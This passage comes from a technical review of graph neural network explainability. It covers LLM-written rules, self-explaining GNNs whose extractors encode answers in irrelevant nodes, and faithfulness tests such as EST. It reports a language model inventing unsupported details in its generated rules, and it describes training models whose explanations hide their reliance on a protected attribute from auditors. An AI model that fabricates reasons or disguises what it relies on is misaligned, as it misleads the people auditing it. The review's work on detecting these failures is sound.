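To test the ranking, Sahoo and Mishra added a meaningless feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, then trained new GNNs. GRAFT ranked the feature among the top three in all 11 tests, and first in nine of them. This is a sensible check, but they acknowledge that counting which features are common in the class would have found it too. The test also didn't cover whether the language model would report a meaningless feature in its sentences, leave it out or invent a reason for it, which matters more to people who read only the rule.

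It is unclear where some of the details in the printed rules came from. The prompts in the paper give the language model some background on the dataset, the name of one class and the scores for that class. Yet the rule for "theory" papers contains the claim that reinforcement-learning papers score near zero on the same words, and a rule for database papers includes a figure for how stable the explanation is across training runs. Unless the background text contained these details, the language model made them up.

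Graduate students and collaborators rated 34 rules from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was between 4.38 and 4.79 on the five datasets, and 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5. There are several reasons not to take this as evidence that the rules describe the GNNs well:

- The accuracy question was whether the rule correctly describes the class. A rule can be right about diabetes research and wrong about how a GNN recognises it.
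- The highest score, 4.79, was for a set of photography products whose features, according to the paper, have no names. The language model and the raters did know the names of the classes, which may have been enough to write a plausible rule and to approve of it.
- Raters were within one point of each other in 87% of comparisons, which Sahoo and Mishra take as a sign of consistency. But if 93% of ratings are 4 or 5, two people rating at random would both choose one of these at least 0.93 × 0.93 = 86% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

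Sahoo and Mishra attribute the low agreement to the lack of variation in the scores, which is statistically correct. That lack of variation also means the ratings provide almost no information about which rules are better.

They acknowledge not including rules written from shuffled features. That control would be easy to add to any of these studies. Researchers could randomly reassign the importance scores before giving them to the language model, then ask people to rate the resulting texts alongside the real ones. If people rated the shuffled versions just as highly, they would be responding to the writing and their own knowledge of the subject, and the ratings would not be evidence about the GNN.

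## Can an explanation be readable and still misdescribe the model?

A language model that explains a GNN's prediction can invent reasons because it works from outside the GNN. GNNExplainer and similar methods also work from outside. A self-explaining GNN is meant to close this gap by making the explanation part of the prediction. It has two parts, which developers train together:

1. An extractor, itself a GNN, reads the whole graph and gives each node or edge a score between 0 and 1. The high-scoring ones form a subgraph.
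2. A classifier receives only this subgraph and predicts the class.

The prediction is g(e(G)), where G is the graph, e is the extractor that selects a subgraph, and g is the classifier. The classifier receives only this subgraph, so the subgraph seems to be the reason for the prediction by construction. Training rewards correct predictions and usually penalises large subgraphs, which keeps the explanations short.

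Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explainable models and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. The most serious flaw found since then comes from the extractor, which receives the whole input and can therefore compute the answer before the classifier runs.

### How the answer gets through an irrelevant node

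Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, illustrate the flaw with graphs of red and blue nodes. The task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no links and no bearing on the answer. This self-explaining GNN gets every graph right:

- The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
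- The classifier answers "yes" if it receives the violet node and "no" if it receives the green one.

For a graph with five red and three blue nodes, the extractor selects only the green node as the explanation, and the classifier correctly answers "no". The node encodes an answer that the extractor has already found, and another model could be just as accurate with the two colours swapped.

The usual training objective favours this solution. The SMGNN method, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the share of nodes selected. With a penalty weight of 0.4, selecting one of the ten nodes adds 0.04 to the loss, while selecting all eight red and blue nodes adds 0.32. Neither model makes mistakes, so the misleading one has the lower loss.

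Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a code achieves the lowest possible loss for SMGNN, GSAT and three other methods. The proof assumes that every graph contains an irrelevant node for each class and that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing. A second theorem covers irrelevant subgraphs that appear in only some graphs. If these are no larger than the true explanation, selecting them gives a loss at least as low as selecting the true explanation. Neither theorem implies that training will find such a solution.

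A single green node is about as small and tidy as an explanation gets. But a reader who concluded from it that green means "no" could not predict the model's output for a new graph, because every graph has a green node.

### Planting a false explanation

Azzolin and colleagues first tested whether real networks can learn such codes by training some to do so on purpose. They added a loss term that rewarded the extractor for selecting irrelevant nodes the researchers had chosen, and they switched off the penalties on size. The table shows the results for GSAT, in percent. The last column is an F1 score for how well the explanations matched the planted ones.

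| Task | Planted explanation | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, with planting | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue than red nodes? | Green or violet node | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Which handwritten digit? | Background patches of the image | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Is the molecule mutagenic? | All hydrogen or all carbon atoms | 80.6 | 79.6 | 95.0 |
| Is the text positive or negative? | Comma or full stop | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 |

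The results for SMGNN and a third method, DIR, were similar, except that SMGNN's match on the texts was only 59%. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to test texts that differ from the training data. On the digits, SMGNN was more accurate with planted explanations (95% against 90%). The molecules are the least clear case, because the arrangement of the carbon atoms may contain real information about a molecule.

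Misleading explanations can also appear when nobody plants them. Azzolin and colleagues trained the three methods normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations. SMGNN was 99% accurate on the coloured graphs and highlighted green and violet nodes. On the digits it was 87% accurate and highlighted the background. But GSAT correctly marked the digits, and SMGNN mostly marked emotional words in the texts. Developers can't tell in advance which kind of explanation they will get.

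GSAT's explanations of the coloured graphs are more likely to mislead a reader. GSAT typically marked one red node when the answer was "no" and one blue node when it was "yes". These explanations look sensible, but they don't show that the model has to compare all the red and blue nodes.

### A better test

The green node does well on both standard fidelity scores. When the model is given only the green node, there are no red or blue nodes to compare, so the extractor selects green again and the answer stays "no". This gives a perfect Fidelity− of 0. When the green node is removed, the classifier has no usable input and gives both answers a probability of 0.5. Fidelity+ is then 0.5, which suggests that the green node matters. The classifier does depend on it, but the node had no part in working out the answer.

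Azzolin and colleagues ran several faithfulness measures on the planted explanations, which a good measure should reject. On the coloured graphs, three measures rejected almost none of them. One of the three only removes edges, so it cannot detect a model that counts nodes. For some models, Fidelity− missed nearly all the false explanations of texts, and Fidelity+ missed nearly all those of molecules.

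Their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation and removes other nodes and edges at random. It runs the whole model on each reduced graph and records the largest change in the prediction:

EST = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all graphs G′ that contain the explanation and are part of G

Here f is the whole model and d measures the difference between two predictions. There are far too many possible reduced graphs to check them all, so the main experiments used 50 random ones.

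In the example with five red and three blue nodes, each of these nodes has a 50% chance of staying. About 14% of the reduced graphs have more blue nodes than red ones, so 50 attempts will almost certainly include one. The answer then changes to "yes" although the green node is still there, and EST rejects the explanation. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, however, only about one reduced graph in 700,000 would have more blue nodes than red ones, so EST would almost certainly miss the problem.

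This probably helps explain why EST also misses many false explanations. In cases where other measures rejected almost none, EST rejected about half or more. For GSAT on the coloured graphs, its rejection rate rose to about 65% with more attempts.

EST rarely rejected good explanations. When Azzolin and colleagues trained models to mark everything relevant to the task, EST rejected about 1% of the explanations on the coloured graphs and up to 7% on the digits. A measure that replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph rejected at least 76% on the coloured graphs.

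An explanation can also pass EST by including too much. GSAT marked every word in the texts, and EST rejected none of these explanations. EST can also produce false alarms, because a reduced graph may be so unusual that this alone changes the model's answer. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

### Hiding a sensitive attribute

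Most people would be suspicious of an explanation that highlighted a comma. Azzolin and colleagues tested whether a more convincing explanation could hide what a model relies on. They coloured two corners of each digit image, using a different colour for each digit, to stand in for a protected attribute such as ethnicity. They then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its immediate surroundings, as people would expect.

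| | SMGNN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Match with the expected explanation (F1) | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy after swapping the colours | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy after blacking out the digit | 9.6% | 8.7% |

The models relied heavily on the colours, which the explanations never showed. They also needed the digit, since their accuracy without it was about the same as random guessing. Even EST, the best measure, rejected only 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's.

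Only someone who controls the training can plant an explanation like this, but a company that sells both a model and its explanations has that control. A bank could buy a fraud detector that always highlights a neat triangle of accounts, while the extractor bases its choice partly on the customers' nationality. An auditor who saw only the triangles would have no reason to suspect this. Changing the nationality in the data and rerunning the model would be a more direct test, the same kind that exposed the colours.

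Explainers that work from outside the model can also miss a sensitive attribute, even if nobody is trying to hide it. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested eight explainers on artificial data with a protected attribute. When the attribute strongly affected the correct answer, most explainers produced similar explanations before and after the researchers changed the attribute.

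### When the odd explanation is right

An explanation can also look wrong because the model is wrong. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a method that explains a class by generating graphs that a GNN confidently assigns to it. One GNN was 99.6% accurate at recognising small planted motifs. One motif was a group of four nodes all linked to one another, but the graphs generated for its class did not look like it.

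The researchers compared the strange graphs with the real motif, worked out what they had in common, and guessed that the GNN had learned this simpler pattern instead. They then built other motifs to test the guess. The GNN wrongly gave six of these a much higher probability of belonging to the class than of not belonging to it. The strange graphs had revealed a real mistake that could not be seen from the GNN's 99.6% accuracy. Yet the method would have scored worse because of these graphs in a survey that asked experts which graph best represented the class.

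In a similar case from chemistry, a mutagenicity model treated the isocyanate group as protective. In both cases, a low plausibility score could not show whether the explainer or the model was wrong.

A model can also be right without using the expected pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a GNN that has to distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. The GNN can detect only B and answer "A" whenever B is absent. A faithful explainer would then not mark motif A, even though people would expect it to.

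Some evidence supports scoring explainers by how well their explanations agree with known patterns. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explainers on three datasets with such patterns. The explainers that agreed better with the patterns also tended to do better on tests of sufficiency and necessity. Agreement may therefore be a reasonable way to rank explainers, provided someone has checked that the model learned the expected pattern.

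### Which evaluation problems have researchers fixed?

Himmelhuber and colleagues raised this problem in 2021. They fed different parts of the BA-Shapes graph to a GNN and measured how uncertain its predictions were. For nodes at the top of a house, the average entropy was 1.21 with the whole house and 1.25 with only the node itself, so the rest of the house hardly helped. For nodes at the left shoulder, a triangle or a square alone was enough for the right prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that marked only the triangle would have scored lower for leaving out edges that the model may not have needed.

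Their second criticism concerned the area under the ROC curve. GNNExplainer scored 0.98 for the shoulder nodes on this measure but only 0.51 on the area under the precision-recall curve. A made-up example shows how the ROC score can be misleadingly high. Suppose a graph has 300 edges, six of which form the house, and an explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the house edges next. Each house edge still ranks above 288 of the 294 other edges, so the ROC score is 0.98, but a drawing of the top six edges contains no part of the house. The precision-recall score is about 0.35, which reflects what a reader would see much better.

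The third problem was the cut-off for how many edges to draw. It changed many predictions. It also gave explainers an unfair advantage, because researchers chose the number of edges to match the planted motif, and nobody knows that number for real data.

Researchers have since made progress on all three:

- **The expected pattern.** Some now check whether the model uses it. Proszewska and colleagues did this for molecules by replacing the relevant atoms with carbon.
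- **The score.** Some now report other measures, but the ROC score remains common, including in Proszewska and colleagues' benchmark.
- **The cut-off.** *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) always takes the top 10% of edges within two steps of a node and compares them with a random selection of the same size. It combines tests of sufficiency and necessity, so an explanation that changes the prediction loses points.

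Removing parts of a graph can distort fidelity scores, so *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses these scores only to compare explainers under the same conditions. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

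### The case for repairing self-explaining models

Some developers of self-explaining GNNs accept that the explanations are unreliable but think the problem can be fixed. The 2025 paper *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports that models trained with different random seeds give different explanations. It attributes the differences to a weak penalty on explanation size, which lets in unnecessary edges, and recommends combining the explanations of several models.

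A model often gives a different explanation when it receives its own explanation as input, which is another sign that the explanation may misdescribe the model. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add a short round of training that makes the two explanations more alike. They report that this improves explanations across several datasets and measures without changing the models' design.

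Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, offer a correction that needs no training. They argue that some edges get high scores only because of the messages around them, and that these scores change when the first explanation alters those messages. The method therefore runs the model twice and lowers the scores that changed:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change)

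where η sets the strength of the correction, and negative results become 0. Suppose η is 1. An edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.4 drops to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while an edge that scores 0.8 both times stays at 0.8 and moves ahead of it. This adds only 4–6% to the computing time.

These repairs should help with stray edges, but a consistent explanation can still be false. If the model of red and blue nodes receives only the green node, it selects that node again, so this false explanation is perfectly consistent.

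A weak penalty on size lets in unnecessary edges, but a strong one isn't a safe solution either, because it can reward irrelevant codes. When Tai and colleagues raised the penalty to its highest setting on an artificial dataset, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%, and even the scores of the edges in the planted motif became unstable. Users see only the resulting subgraph, so they can't tell whether the penalty was right.

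### Which tasks can a subgraph explain?

Even an extractor that isn't designed to mislead can give poor explanations on some tasks. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that, under idealised conditions, common training objectives lead to the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the whole graph, which the paper calls a trivial explanation.

Suppose one model answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another answers "yes" if every node has an edge. Both say "yes" to a triangle, and for both, the smallest subgraph that also gets a "yes" is a single edge. Whenever the two models give the same answer, they have the same trivial explanations, so a reader couldn't tell the models apart from these explanations, however many they saw.

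The subgraph works much better for tasks of the form "there is a …", such as detecting a motif. Adding nodes and edges to a graph cannot remove a triangle it already contains, so the triangle is enough for a "yes" whatever else is in the graph. In the fraud example, this is true of the rule "a triangle or a square", but not of "exactly one triangle" or "no link to a verified shop", because adding another triangle or a link to a verified shop would change the answer.

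For other tasks, better explanations exist but can be very large. For example, an explanation that guarantees every node has an edge must include an edge for every node, so it grows with the graph. Finding such explanations can also require testing every possible subgraph.

The proposed remedy is a dual-channel GNN, which combines a self-explaining GNN with a simple rule about the totals of the nodes' features. It learns which of the two to use:

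| Task | What the model used | Accuracy of dual-channel SMGNN | Accuracy of plain SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common? | Rule | 100% | 99% |
| Is there a ring and at least two red nodes? | Both | 100% | 95% |
| Which motif is present? | Subgraph | 93% | 93% |

In the second task, the rule counted the red nodes and the subgraph showed the ring. This pair is far easier to read than a single subgraph showing both. Removing either channel lowered accuracy to 50%. On five real datasets, the dual-channel models were about as accurate as the plain ones.

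However, the guarantee for motifs depends on the idealised condition that the classifier applies the same rule to a fragment as to a whole graph. The classifier that treats green as "no" breaks this condition because it has only learned a code. The subgraph half of a dual-channel GNN is still a model such as GSAT or SMGNN, so it could learn a code too. A subgraph can be a good explanation for a motif task, but someone still has to test whether the model's subgraph is one.
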